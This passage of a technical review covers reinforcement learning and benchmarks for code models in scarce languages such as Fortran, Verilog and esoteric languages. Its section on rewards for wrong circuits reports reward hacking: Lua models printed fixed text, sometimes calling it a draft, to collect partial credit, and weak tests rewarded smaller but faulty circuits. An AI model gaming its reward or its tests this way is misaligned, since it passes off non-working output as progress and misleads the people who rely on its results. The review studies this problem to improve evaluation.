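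In Fortran, a small number of initial successes was enough for reinforcement learning to work. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded on 158 of about 172,000 attempts at the training tasks, or 0.09%. If these successes were spread evenly, only about 3% of the groups of attempts would contain one. During training, the model produced 11,400 correct programs, whereas collecting the untrained model's correct answers for fine-tuning would have yielded only 158 examples.

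Two small models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, did not improve, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them. Their size alone doesn't explain this, because SmolLM3, which also has 3 billion parameters, rose from 1–2% to 6–8% in Lua, Julia and R.

Much of what the models learned was the language itself. In a sample of OCaml programs, the share with syntax errors fell from 55% to 35%, and the share that misused built-in functions fell from 60% to 32%. Logic errors rose from 18% to 25%, probably because they only become visible once a program has no other errors. A language model classified the errors, so the figures are approximate.

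After training on Lua, the 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 10% to 3% in R and from 10% to 6.6% in Julia. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues write that the training doesn't lower performance in other languages, but their results support this for Python and not for the scarce languages.

They also compared reinforcement learning with distillation, which means fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote Fortran solutions to 1,987 of the contest problems, and Qwen 3 4B reached only 3% after fine-tuning on them, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning. Sonnet solved only 12% of the test problems, and the researchers don't mention testing its solutions, so many of the training examples were probably wrong. Outside code, *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning two small models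 on worked solutions to artificial maths problems raised one model's score on real questions about Wikipedia articles by 4 points and lowered the other's by 2. Reinforcement learning on the same kind of problems raised their scores by 12 and 7 points respectively.

### CodeV-R1: testbenches made by rule

Tests for Verilog have to compare a module's outputs at every clock tick. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses rules to generate such tests from a reference module. Yosys first lists the reference's ports and their widths, identifies the clock, and determines whether the reset takes effect only on a clock edge and whether a 1 or a 0 triggers it.

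A simulator then feeds the same random inputs to the reference and to the model's module. A circuit without memory receives 100 sequences of 1,000 inputs. A clocked circuit runs for 100 sequences of 500 ticks with a proper reset at the start, and again with resets at random moments. If the circuit has several reset signals, the program tries every combination that doesn't conflict. The model gets a reward of 0 if any output is wrong.

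To test the method, Zhu and colleagues compared each reference module with itself. The rule-made testbenches wrongly reported a difference in 0.3% of cases, compared with 7.6% for testbenches written by DeepSeek-V3. When DeepSeek-V3 inserted subtle bugs into clocked modules, the rule-made testbenches caught 65% of them and the model-written ones 40%. About a third of modules with such bugs would therefore still earn the full reward under the rule-made testbenches. Random inputs often miss rare cases. If a module must react to one particular value of a 32-bit input, 100,000 random inputs have about a 1 in 43,000 chance of including it.

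The same testbenches also filtered the reinforcement learning tasks, by checking that DeepSeek-R1 had rebuilt each original module correctly from its description alone.

The researchers fine-tuned before using reinforcement learning because they had chosen tasks that two Qwen 2.5 Coder models failed in all five attempts. Direct reinforcement learning would have produced mostly groups of attempts with no success. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 87,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers, including its reasoning. They then removed the tasks that the fine-tuned model solved in all five attempts, which left about 3,100.

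| Benchmark (pass@1) | Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | After distillation | After reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval, newer version | 31.3% | 65.2% | 68.8% | 77.5% |
| RTLLM, newer version | 36.1% | 57.2% | 68.0% | 64.7% |

Distillation contributed most of the improvement, but reinforcement learning raised the small model's score above its teacher's on RTLLM. The gain on VerilogEval was smaller. Zhu and colleagues point out that their training tasks resemble RTLLM's more closely than VerilogEval's, and that 29% of the VerilogEval problems use tables or diagrams, where their model solved 55% and DeepSeek-R1 solved 78%. As in OCaml, training mainly removed language errors. The number of VerilogEval answers that didn't compile fell from 332 to 173, while those that compiled but failed in simulation fell only from 1,825 to 1,725.

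*VeriReason* (2025) also reports large gains from testbench rewards, with up to 2.8 times the baseline's pass@1. That figure includes the effect of fine-tuning.

### RTL-Interact: a model that calls the tools itself

CodeV-R1 uses a simulator only in training and writes its answer without running it. In *RTL-Interact*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to use design tools while they work. Some of the team also worked on CodeV-R1, and they reused its data and testbench generator. The models can request a simulation, a search for suspicious code, a report on the circuit's size and speed, or a comparison with an existing design.

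Training took three stages, starting from Qwen 3 with 8 and 32 billion parameters:

1. Fine-tuning on the 87,000 CodeV-R1 examples, which contain reasoning but no tool use.
2. Fine-tuning on 13,480 records of DeepSeek-V3.2 writing a design, testing it, reading the result and revising. About 9,000 tasks ask for a whole module, 3,000 for a missing part of one, and 1,500 for an improvement to a working design.
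3. Reinforcement learning on about 8,000 of the same tasks, without those that the fine-tuned model solved five times out of five.

The checks on the second stage's data varied in strictness. For missing parts and improvements, the final design had to match the original module. For whole modules, it only had to synthesize and pass a testbench that DeepSeek had written itself. A model that misreads a specification can put the same mistake into both the design and the test.

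The 8-billion-parameter model did better when tool use was the second training stage rather than the first. On CVDP, a benchmark of 302 design, repair and optimisation problems, it solved 29.5% of the tasks with tool use second and 25.5% with tool use first, given the same amount of training text. With tool use first, it also stopped using tools by the end of the two stages. Training on tool use alone gave 28.5%, so the extra stage helped only slightly.

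In the third stage, the model makes eight attempts at each task. CodeV-R1's testbench generator compares the final design with a reference that the model can't see. A wrong design earns 0. A correct one earns 1.5 if the model's own first check succeeded, 1.2 if a later check succeeded after revisions, and 0.8 if the last check failed or the model never checked properly.

| Model (pass@1) | CVDP | VerilogEval, completing code | VerilogEval, from a specification | RTLLM |
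|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, no tools | 18.9% | 46.5% | 53.7% | 45.2% |
| After fine-tuning | 39.5% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 76.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 44.9% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3 32B, no tools | 27.2% | 64.0% | 70.3% | 64.4% |
| After fine-tuning | 42.5% | 76.7% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 80.3% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools (the teacher) | 46.7% | 67.9% | 78.8% | 68.8% |

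Reinforcement learning added five to six points on CVDP, where the larger model outscored its teacher. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two commercial models from 2025, both reached 51.5% with the same tools. The gains were 1.6 to 4.5 points on VerilogEval and 1.2 points on RTLLM, or three more correct answers out of 250.

The gain on CVDP depended almost entirely on the graded reward. With a simple reward of 1 or 0, the smaller model scored 39.7%, about the same as before reinforcement learning. The graded reward likely helped in part by reducing how often responses hit the length limit, which would usually leave the model without a final answer. The fine-tuned model hit the limit in 33.7% of its attempts, and the graded reward cut this to 15.2%. Shi and colleagues did not test whether a simple penalty for long answers would have worked as well.

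The graded reward strongly favors brevity when it is converted to an advantage. If all eight attempts are correct, four at the first check and four after revisions, the mean reward is 1.35 and the standard deviation is 0.15, so the revised answers get an advantage of −1. A wrong answer gets the same advantage under a simple reward if half of its group passes. During training, the average number of tool calls fell from 4.7 to 1.7.

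The model's handling of a frequency divider, a circuit whose output alternates more slowly than its clock, changed with training. To divide by four, the output must flip every two ticks, but the original Qwen model's design flipped it every four. The fine-tuned model wrote a correct divider, then ran two more simulations after the first had passed. After reinforcement learning, the model tested four division factors in a single simulation.

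A separate test on 100 CVDP tasks suggests that reinforcement learning improved revision more than first drafts. Without tools, the smaller model solved 27 tasks before reinforcement learning and 26 after. When it received a faulty design with an error report and had one chance to fix it, its successes rose from 26 to 35. All of these results are for single modules. The researchers have not yet trained on whole projects, where an error may lie in how modules connect.

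### Rewards for wrong circuits

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give any answer that passes the tests, including wrong ones. Weak tests therefore do more harm in training than in a single evaluation.

*NotSoTiny* (2025) reports that testbenches from Tiny Tapeout, a project for manufacturing small chip designs, pass 95–97% of all code that compiles. At a 96% pass rate, all eight compiling attempts in a group would pass 72% of the time, so a model could learn little from these tests beyond how to compile. *iCoder-27B* (2026) describes a hidden fault that also made tests too lenient. Some testbenches stopped before finishing their checks, and the training program counted the absence of an error message as success. The developers fixed this by rewarding only an explicit pass.

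Partial credit can also reward the wrong behavior. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave 0.2 to programs that ran without crashing but printed the wrong answer. Suppose an honest attempt is right 10% of the time, wrong 40% of the time and crashes otherwise. It earns 0.18 on average, while a program that just prints "0" earns at least 0.2. The models learned to print fixed text, sometimes calling it a draft, and scored 13% and 16% on held-out Lua problems in two runs, compared with 25% without partial credit. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports a similar problem for Dafny, a language whose compiler tries to prove programs correct. The reward included credit for code that compiled without a proof, so a rising reward didn't by itself show that the model had become better at proofs.

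Rewarding a model for small circuits is especially risky because a circuit that leaves out a function is usually smaller. In *SiliconGym*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined 54 designs that passed simulation and seemed to take up at least 5% less area than their references. Stricter checks rejected 31, of which 24 behaved differently from the reference on some input, five relied on starting values that the finished chip wouldn't have, and two had the wrong ports. One audio module was 35% smaller because it used narrower counters, and its output first went wrong at step 19.

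Even a good test can return a wrong reward if the computer runs short of memory. Zhang and colleagues found a 23-line module whose test used up to 16 GB. When they ran four identical copies at once, three passed and one failed.

A formal equivalence check would catch far more faults, but *VeriInteresting* (2026) notes that it takes more computation and needs a trusted reference design. *ChipMATE* (2026) needs no reference design when its models are in use. One model writes the Verilog, another writes a Python program that imitates the circuit, and a tool compares their outputs tick by tick. Both models start from the same description, so they could still misread it in the same way.

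### The cost of running the checks

Reinforcement learning needs much more computation than fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues used about 620 GPU hours to fine-tune CodeV-R1 on 87,000 examples and about 2,030 for reinforcement learning on 3,100 tasks. Their simulator handled 15 tests per second, so checking the 2,048 or more attempts in each step took at least 137 seconds. Over 300 steps, checking took more than 11 of the 127 hours of training. Writing the attempts and updating the model presumably took most of the rest.

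As the model improved, more groups passed completely and became useless for training, so it had to generate extra groups. Zhu and colleagues made training 1.25 times as fast by predicting how many groups each step would need.

Synthesis can take much longer than simulation, and a few slow designs can hold up a whole batch. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a single design ran for 75 seconds, and the system had to wait for it for a minute after the model had finished writing. Starting each check as soon as its answer was ready, instead of waiting for the whole batch, cut the time for 256 answers from 115 to 90 seconds.

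Developers can train with free simulators such as Icarus Verilog. A model trained with Icarus scored 44.1% on VerilogEval under a commercial simulator, and one trained with the commercial simulator scored 44.2%. Rewards for efficient circuits carried over less well from free to commercial tools. Of 178 answers that were more efficient than their reference designs in the free synthesis flow, only 34 were still more efficient in the commercial one.

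The largest obstacle is the time needed to check large designs. Checking a module takes one or two seconds on average, but Zhang and colleagues needed about 3.7 hours to run Earlgrey, a complete open-source chip design, through simulation, synthesis and a rough placement of its parts. Checking eight attempts at a task of that size would take more than a day of tool time.

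## How Verilog models perform on tasks unlike their training data

Most Verilog training sets consist of short modules that a free simulator can check within seconds. Chip engineers also extend, connect and repair large designs, but public data includes little of this work. Benchmarks now range from textbook exercises to whole projects, so their scores give some idea of how models perform on tasks unlike their training data.

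### Benchmarks from exercises to repositories

VerilogEval, the most widely used Verilog benchmark, takes its problems from the HDLBits teaching site. The version with human-written descriptions has 156 problems. Eryilmaz (2026) reports in *ChipCraftBrain* that the average solution is 16 lines long and synthesizes to 31 cells. RTLLM contains small but complete designs, such as pipelined multipliers, memories and clock dividers. Yang and colleagues list 30 designs in its first version and 50 in its second.

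NVIDIA's CVDP (Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems) adds tasks that start from existing code. The company's engineers wrote 783 problems, some of which involve testbenches or questions about code. People outside the company mostly use the 302 code-writing problems that run with free tools. The model completes a partial module in 94 of these, writes one from a specification in 78, changes a design in 55, improves one in 40, and fixes a bug in 35. Another 166 problems are agentic, meaning the model must use commands to find and edit files in a project.

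ChipBench has 45 Verilog-writing problems based on open-source processors and competition sites. Thirty are self-contained, six require the model to use other modules, and nine are parts of a processor. RealBench has 60 tasks from four open-source designs, including encryption circuits, an SD card controller and a small processor. Some tasks require the model to write a whole system, and the tests run every line of the reference designs.

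For *MHRC-Bench*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 583 hardware repositories and removed one to five lines from each test file. The model must fill in the missing lines. The Verilog tasks depend on an average of four other files.

| Test | Tasks in Verilog | Typical size | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerilogEval | 156 | 16 lines, 31 cells | Starting point: teaching exercises |
| RTLLM | 50 | Small complete designs | Several modules in one design |
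| CVDP, code-writing | 302 | 43 lines | Changing, improving and repairing existing code |
| CVDP, agentic, free tools | 92 | A small project | Finding and editing files |
| ChipBench | 45 | 62 lines, 439 cells | Processor parts |
| RealBench | 60 | Modules and whole systems | Real designs with long specifications |
| MHRC-Bench | 508 | One to five missing lines | Code that depends on the rest of a repository |

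### The same models on different tests

*CktFormalizer* (Xiong, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested two small Verilog models, RTLCoder and CodeV, and a large general model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, on VerilogEval, RTLLM, ResBench and 168 CVDP problems. RTLCoder was trained on the dataset of the same name.

| Model | VerilogEval | RTLLM | ResBench | CVDP, 168 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder | 43.6% | 22.0% | 51.8% | 7.7% |
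| CodeV | 42.3% | 32.0% | 50.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 94.2% | 74.0% | 84.0% | 50.0% |

All three models did much worse on CVDP than on VerilogEval. RTLCoder's answers compiled 85.7% of the time on CVDP, slightly more often than on VerilogEval, so its drop came from valid Verilog that described the wrong circuit. CodeV's drop came partly from invalid code, since only half of its CVDP answers compiled, compared with 91.7% on VerilogEval.

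The total scores are consistent with CVDP simply being harder for every model, and they don't show that small models have a special problem with unfamiliar tasks. CodeV kept a tenth of its score and GPT-5.6-sol kept half, but they started from very different levels, so the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks is a fairer comparison. This ratio fell roughly sixteenfold for both models, from 0.73 to 0.044 for CodeV and from about 16 to about 1 for GPT-5.6-sol. It fell ninefold for RTLCoder.

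### Harder tasks and unfamiliar tasks

CVDP's separate categories are more informative. Eryilmaz reproduces results from the paper on ACE-RTL, an agentic system from NVIDIA. In those results, each model answered every problem five times without feedback.

| Model | Completing a module | Writing from a specification | Changing a design | Fixing a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTLCoder, 7 billion parameters | 5.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
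| CodeV, 7 billion | 7.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CraftRTL, 15 billion | 18.0% | 16.4% | 5.1% | 8.6% |
| ScaleRTL, 32 billion | 33.3% | 30.9% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 43.6% | 49.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5 | 42.9% | 51.3% | 54.3% | 60.0% |

For the two general models, fixing bugs was the easiest category and completing modules the hardest. The order was almost reversed for CraftRTL, which solved only a third as many design changes as completions. If the tasks differed only in difficulty, roughly the same categories should be hard for all the models. The small models' trouble with changes and repairs is therefore more likely due to unfamiliarity with those tasks.

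Unlike the other specialised models, ScaleRTL has similar scores in all four categories. It is larger than the others and learned from long worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1. Either difference could explain its better results on changes and repairs, but the table doesn't show how much each contributed.

This pattern helps explain how fine-tuning can raise a VerilogEval score and achieve little elsewhere. CraftRTL's large gain on VerilogEval came partly from examples modelled on that benchmark's diagrams and on the model's own mistakes in it. Four things about such training carry over poorly:

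- Part of the gain comes from learning the expected form of the answer, which differs between benchmarks.
- Nearly all the examples go from a short description to a complete new module. A request to add a second write port to a memory without disturbing the rest requires the model to read code first and preserve most of it.
- The circuits are small. A model can learn the usual way to write a counter or a multiplexer without learning how a dozen signals in a bus controller depend on each other.
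- Exercises state nearly everything the designer needs, whereas the behavior a CVDP task requires may depend partly on the code that comes with it.

Circuit size also matters, independently of the type of task. Eryilmaz's own system, ChipCraftBrain, combines several Claude-based agents with up to five rounds of error feedback. It solved 97.2% of VerilogEval on average and 94.7% of the 302 CVDP problems, but only 33.3% of ChipBench. Within ChipBench, it solved 11 of the 30 self-contained problems, which average 323 cells, and only one of the nine processor parts, which average 862. Size isn't the only factor, because it solved a higher share of the problems that use other modules (three of six), even though these are slightly larger than the self-contained ones. The processor and multi-module groups are so small that a single answer shifts their results a lot.

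The high CVDP score is also partly due to 59 sets of hints for particular types of circuit, which Eryilmaz wrote while studying the system's failures on VerilogEval, CVDP and ChipBench. Some target specific components that the base model reliably got wrong.

MHRC-Bench tests more directly whether training carries over to unfamiliar projects, because its training and test repositories don't overlap. Models fill gaps in the code given the text before and after each gap, and Zou and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the original exactly. The base version of Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B filled 15.6% of the gaps in Verilog and SystemVerilog. After fine-tuning on the training repositories it filled 39.0%, compared with 34.4% for GPT-5 and 31.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fine-tuning therefore helped on hardware projects the model had never seen, though part of the gain could come from learning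 common naming and layout, since exact matching counts a correct circuit as wrong if it is written in a different style.

On the subset of tasks that Zou and colleagues could run through tests, a fine-tuned Qwen 14B passed 71.9% of those in C++ for hardware, compared with 68.0% for GPT-5. In VHDL, no commercial model passed more than 11% of the tasks, while two of the fine-tuned models passed 18.3%. Zou and colleagues attribute the low VHDL scores partly to the language having less public code and partly to its strict types, which turn small mistakes into fatal errors.

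No published comparison fully separates difficulty from unfamiliarity. The later tests in the series have longer specifications, larger circuits, less common subjects and different answer formats all at once, and their test programs also differ in strictness. A benchmark could separate these factors by keeping the circuit constant, for example by having a model write a queue from a description, extend a working copy of it, and repair a broken copy.

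### Results in 2026

#### Thirty-two models on short tasks

In February and March 2026, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 32 models five attempts each at 155 VerilogEval and 47 RTLLM problems. For *Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation*, they required each answer to compile, synthesize and pass the tests. They then compared the resulting circuit with an expert's reference:

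cost = 0.5 × area ratio + 0.5 × delay ratio + 0.1 × extra warnings

quality = 100 / cost, with a maximum of 100

A correct circuit with twice the reference's area and the same delay has a cost of 1.5 and a quality of 67. An answer that fails any check has a quality of zero. The totals give more weight to complex problems.

Gemini 3 Pro came first, solving 87.5% of the weighted tasks in at least one of five attempts. Its average quality was 85.1 for its best answers and 78.5 for a single attempt. All fourteen models that scored above 66 were commercial, and the best open-weight model, MiniMax-M2.5, scored 63.0. Fu and colleagues put the gap between open models and the lowest of the leading group at about ten points, based on DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but in their table MiniMax-M2.5 was only five points behind.

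Models did best on plain combinational logic and worst on state machines, communication protocols and memories, where the weakest models scored close to zero. Only 195 of the 32,320 attempts compiled in the simulator but failed synthesis. Commercial models tended to fail late in the process, while open models more often left out the required outer module or used commands that have no hardware equivalent. Fu and colleagues consider this consistent with training data that contains too much simulation code.

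The original GPT-5 scored 50.5, well below the older GPT-4o at 68.0, which suggests caution about rankings like these. A model's settings can have a large effect on its score. When *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) raised the limit on answer length from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, one model went from 28 to 43 solved tasks out of 60 and from fifth place to first. Under the shorter limit, long reasoning had used up the tokens before the model wrote its code. Other conditions also changed between Bhadra's two runs, and Fu and colleagues used each provider's default settings, so it's unclear whether a limit of this kind affected GPT-5.

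#### Models with tools on CVDP

Earlier studies had tested models mainly on CVDP benchmark problems that need a single answer. Yubeaton, Garg and Hegde (2026) were the first to evaluate models on the benchmark's agentic problems, in *Exploring the Agentic Frontier of Verilog Code Generation*. They compared models that received all the files in the prompt and answered once against agents that had to find the files, edit them and run a compiler and simulator themselves.

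| Model | 302 code-writing problems, one answer | Agentic problems, one answer | Agentic problems, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.6% | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 49.7% | 42.0% | 45.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.4% | 34.1% | 21.7% |
| MiniMax | 33.1% | 23.9% | 23.6% |

Tools helped Claude and GPT and harmed Gemini and Kimi. Much of the harm came from crashes, which ended 39.1% of Kimi's attempts early. A stricter prompt that made the agent read every file, write a plan and compile before submitting cut Kimi's crash rate to 25.0% and Gemini's from 9.1% to 1.7%. Gemini's score rose to 47.6%, the same as without tools. Adding a linter and a synthesis tool made little difference.

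Gemini ran a simulation in 27.2% of its correct attempts and 7.8% of its wrong ones. Simulation may have exposed errors that the model then fixed. But the model may also have simulated more often when a quick test was easy to write, so the figures don't prove that more simulation would raise the score.

#### ChipArc

By November 2026 the scores were far higher. Wang, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) built *ChipArc* around Kimi K3, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The system works like this:

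1. One agent writes up to five drafts, and a fixed program runs the benchmark's official tests on each.
2. If none passes, the program ranks them by how far they got, for example whether they compiled and how many tests they passed. The best draft becomes the starting point.
3. A second agent reads the test results and proposes changes. The program keeps a change only if the rank improves.
4. After 18 rounds, or earlier if progress stops, the system starts again from scratch.

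ChipArc passed 286 of the 302 code-writing problems at about a dollar per solved problem. Over three runs, it solved an average of 88.7 of the 92 agentic problems that run with free tools. It also passed 73 of 75 tasks set in public repositories, which have a median of 52 design files and about 17,000 lines of code.

These figures include problems solved after the first attempt. Kimi K3's first draft passed 182 of the 302 problems (60.3%). That is close to Gemini 3.1 Pro's 58.6% in March and well above the 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in CVDP's original paper. The rest of ChipArc's score comes from repeated attempts with feedback from the official tests. An engineer with a new design usually has no finished testbench to supply that feedback. In RTL-Interact, where models had to test their own work, the best score was 51.5%.

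How much feedback helps depends heavily on its source. Xiong and colleagues let GPT-5.6-sol compile and repair its Verilog for up to 100 turns, but gave it no test results. On all four benchmarks, it solved the same share of problems as it did with a single answer. Compiler feedback adds little for a strong model because the model's remaining errors are in the circuit's behavior.

Most of ChipArc's advantage over a single answer seems to come from the model and the tests rather than the particular system. Wang and colleagues ran modified versions of two earlier agentic systems, ACE-RTL and MAGE, with Kimi K3 and the official tests, and they solved an average of 83.3 and 80.7 of the 92 agentic problems. On ChipBench, ChipArc solved 38.3 of the 43 usable problems and MAGE solved 27.0. MAGE's published result, with another model, was about 37% of all 45 problems.

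ChipArc also keeps a shared memory, in which agents record what worked and what failed in other tasks. On 33 problems that the first stage had failed to solve, the memory raised the average number of repairs from 27.7 to 31.0. Tasks in one benchmark share naming conventions and types of test, so some of this gain probably comes from adapting to CVDP. Wang and colleagues didn't test whether the gain carries over to unrelated designs.

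### Passing designs that are wrong

A pass means only that the tests found no error, so Wang and colleagues re-examined all 448 designs that had passed (89 from the agentic problems, 286 from the code-writing problems and 73 from the repositories). CVDP publishes no solutions, so they had to find other references. For tasks that improve a design without changing its behavior, they used the original design. For bugs that CVDP's makers had inserted into public projects, they used the original file.

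They could compare 216 of the designs with a reference in this way. For most, they ran a formal equivalence check over the first 20 clock ticks after reset, then read the specification to decide whether any difference was a real error. They also reran the simulation tests with 40 different sets of random inputs.

At least 31 of the 448 designs were wrong. A "repaired" network receiver still reported every valid packet as faulty, and a processor core stopped with an error on certain store instructions. A stopwatch passed the official run by luck, then failed 21 of 40 reruns. The repository tasks had the most errors, with 13 wrong among the 46 designs that had a reference. The true total is probably higher, since more than half of the designs had no reference and the formal search covered only 20 ticks.

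Wang and colleagues turned the errors they found into extra tests, which lowered ChipArc's score from 286 to 275 on the code-writing problems and from 73 to 64 on the repository tasks. On the 92 agentic problems, all three systems lost about one task on average, and their ranking stayed the same. But the extra tests came mostly from ChipArc's mistakes, so they may miss errors that only the other systems make.

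Mutation testing can also measure the strength of the tests, without using any model. A program makes a small change to a correct design, such as inverting an output or removing a reset, and checks whether the testbench detects it. Bhadra did this for the 46 of RTLLM's 50 designs that ran correctly with their own tests. The tests caught 56.8% of the 775 changes overall, and 74.0% in the median design. Thirteen designs had tests that caught every change and three had tests that caught none, including an adder whose testbench accepted an inverted sum. Bhadra excluded another design because its official solution fails its own tests.

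Bhadra didn't prove that every undetected change alters the circuit's behavior, so some may have been harmless, and the true detection rate may be higher. Wang and colleagues did check this for CVDP. Its tests rejected 74% of the changes that altered behavior, and ChipBench's rejected 93%. Six of CVDP's test programs pass no matter what the design does.

RTLLM's tests are weakest for its larger designs. They had a median detection rate of 100% on the third of designs with the fewest possible changes and 61.4% on the third with the most. Weak tests therefore probably make the drop from VerilogEval to RTLLM look smaller than it is. ChipBench's strict tests may instead make its tasks look harder than CVDP's.

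### Public exercises and public answers

Contamination is hardest to exclude for VerilogEval, because solutions to the HDLBits exercises are on GitHub and the benchmark has been online since 2023. Developers can also cause contamination unintentionally. Eryilmaz trained the part of ChipCraftBrain that chooses between agents on problems that overlap with VerilogEval, and acknowledges that the benefit of this training can't be separated from memorisation.

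Builders of newer benchmarks have tried several defences, each with a weakness:

- NVIDIA withholds CVDP's solutions. This keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents the kind of audit that Bhadra did for RTLLM, which needs a correct design to alter. The test programs are public, and they reveal a lot about the expected behavior.
- RTL-Repo uses only GitHub projects created after October 2023. Newer models have later training cutoffs, so this protection has largely expired.
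- Zou and colleagues kept their training and test repositories apart. That works for the models they trained themselves, but they can't rule out that GPT-5 or Gemini had learned from the test repositories.
- Bhadra wrote new specifications for 60 tasks and kept the scoring tests private. Each specification contains a unique random string, and a model that can reproduce the string without being shown it has probably trained on the task. The method detects later leaks only, and one person controls the private tests.

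Tests built from real designs are more likely to overlap with a model's training data, because realistic open designs are public. RealBench and many of ChipBench's tasks come from open-source projects. CVDP's repository tasks include files with inserted bugs, and the correct versions are usually still on GitHub, so a model could in principle restore them from memory. ChipArc's errors suggest that this didn't happen consistently, since 13 of the 46 checked designs behaved differently from a correct one. A company could greatly reduce the overlap by building a test from its own unpublished circuits, but it would have to keep them private, so outsiders couldn't verify the scores.

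### Two interpretations of the scores

One interpretation is that the shortage of Verilog code still limits what models can do. Small models with Verilog training solve at most about a fifth of any CVDP category, and they do worst on the kinds of tasks that are rare in public data. More data also still helps. When Zou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of their training set, its results in Verilog and VHDL kept improving, while its results in C++ for hardware peaked at 75%. The base model had already learned a lot of C++, so it had less to gain.

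The other interpretation is that large general models have overcome much of the shortage of training code on module-sized tasks. Kimi K3 writes a passing design for 60% of CVDP's code-writing problems at the first attempt, and eventually for 95% when it has good tests to work against. Even after discounting wrong designs that pass, these results are far better than any specialised model has achieved.

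An experiment by Xiong and colleagues supports this view by separating knowledge of the language from knowledge of circuits. They had GPT-5.6-sol solve the same problems in CktLean, a new hardware language built on the proof assistant Lean, with a few examples in the prompt. With one answer per problem, the model solved 94.2% of VerilogEval in Verilog and 40.4% in CktLean. On CVDP it solved 50.0% and 16.1%, and on RTLLM and ResBench the gap was 11 to 14 points. When it could compile and repair its work, its CktLean score on VerilogEval rose to 83.3%, while its Verilog score didn't change. GPT-5.6-sol thus knows Verilog well, and it fails half of the CVDP problems for reasons other than the language's grammar.

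The two interpretations can both be true because they apply to different models. A company that can't send its designs to an outside provider may have to run a small model on its own computers. Eryilmaz tested one such model, a fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, which solved 36.5% of VerilogEval problems on its own and 75.0% with ChipCraftBrain's hints, tools and repeated attempts. Some of its training examples were solutions to VerilogEval problems, so even these scores are probably too high. For such companies, the lack of open Verilog is still a practical obstacle.

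None of these evaluations tested whether large models can design a large chip from the beginning, where early choices about structure affect every later module and no official test exists to reveal mistakes. Most of the repository tasks that ChipArc solved were repairs to a design that already worked, and only 6 of the 75 required writing a new module from a specification.

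## Using an unfamiliar language without further training

A developer who can't train a model can still put a language's manual in the prompt, add example programs, and let the model run what it writes. Documentation and examples helped little in the Gleam and MoonBit experiments, but each model there answered only once, without running its code. Later studies added interpreters, compilers and a folder for the model's files, with results ranging from almost no improvement to nearly perfect scores.

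### Eighty problems in five strange languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models in esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms such as finding the longest increasing subsequence. Each problem has six tests, and a program must pass all of them. In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved all 80 problems. The table shows the highest number of problems any model solved in each esoteric language.

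| Language | How a program works | GitHub repositories | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | Eight one-character commands change a row of memory cells | 2,028 | 5 |
| Befunge-98 | Commands lie on a grid, and execution can change direction | 86 | 9 |
| Whitespace | Only spaces, tabs and line breaks have a meaning | 125 | 0 |
| Unlambda | Programs consist of functions applied to other functions | 25 | 1 |
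| Shakespeare | The program is a play whose characters hold values | 11 | 2 |

The repository counts include only projects that their owners tagged with the language's name. By the same count, Python has 684,596.

The five models included GPT-5.4 xhigh (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with very high reasoning effort) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Every prompt contained the language's full documentation. Adding three worked examples raised the total from 26 to 31 solved problems, out of 2,000 attempts across all models and languages. That is a gain of 0.25 percentage points, less than the 0.8 points that Sharma and Chopra give in their text.

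Feedback helped a little more. When the models could revise a program up to five times using its output and error messages, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved nine problems in Befunge-98, the best result in the study. Adding a critic, a second model call that analysed each failure, doubled the number of calls but did not improve results further.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15–20% of GPT-5.4's failures were programs that the interpreter couldn't read, and many of the others ran but gave wrong answers. In the other three languages, 70–100% of attempts failed before the program started. Sharma and Chopra attribute this difference to how much public code exists, but Whitespace has more repositories than Befunge-98. The form of the languages is at least as likely an explanation, since Whitespace programs are written in invisible characters, which are hard to get right.

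### The same problems with files and an interpreter

Three months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) tested six coding agents on the same problems, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems of one language in a fixed order and kept its files from one problem to the next. It had a short reference guide to the language and could run programs in the interpreter without limit. It could submit up to three answers per problem, and after each one it saw the test results but not the tests themselves.

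The table shows how many of the 80 problems each agent solved. The last column gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. These scores come from the models' developers and a public leaderboard.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Mean | SWE-bench Verified |
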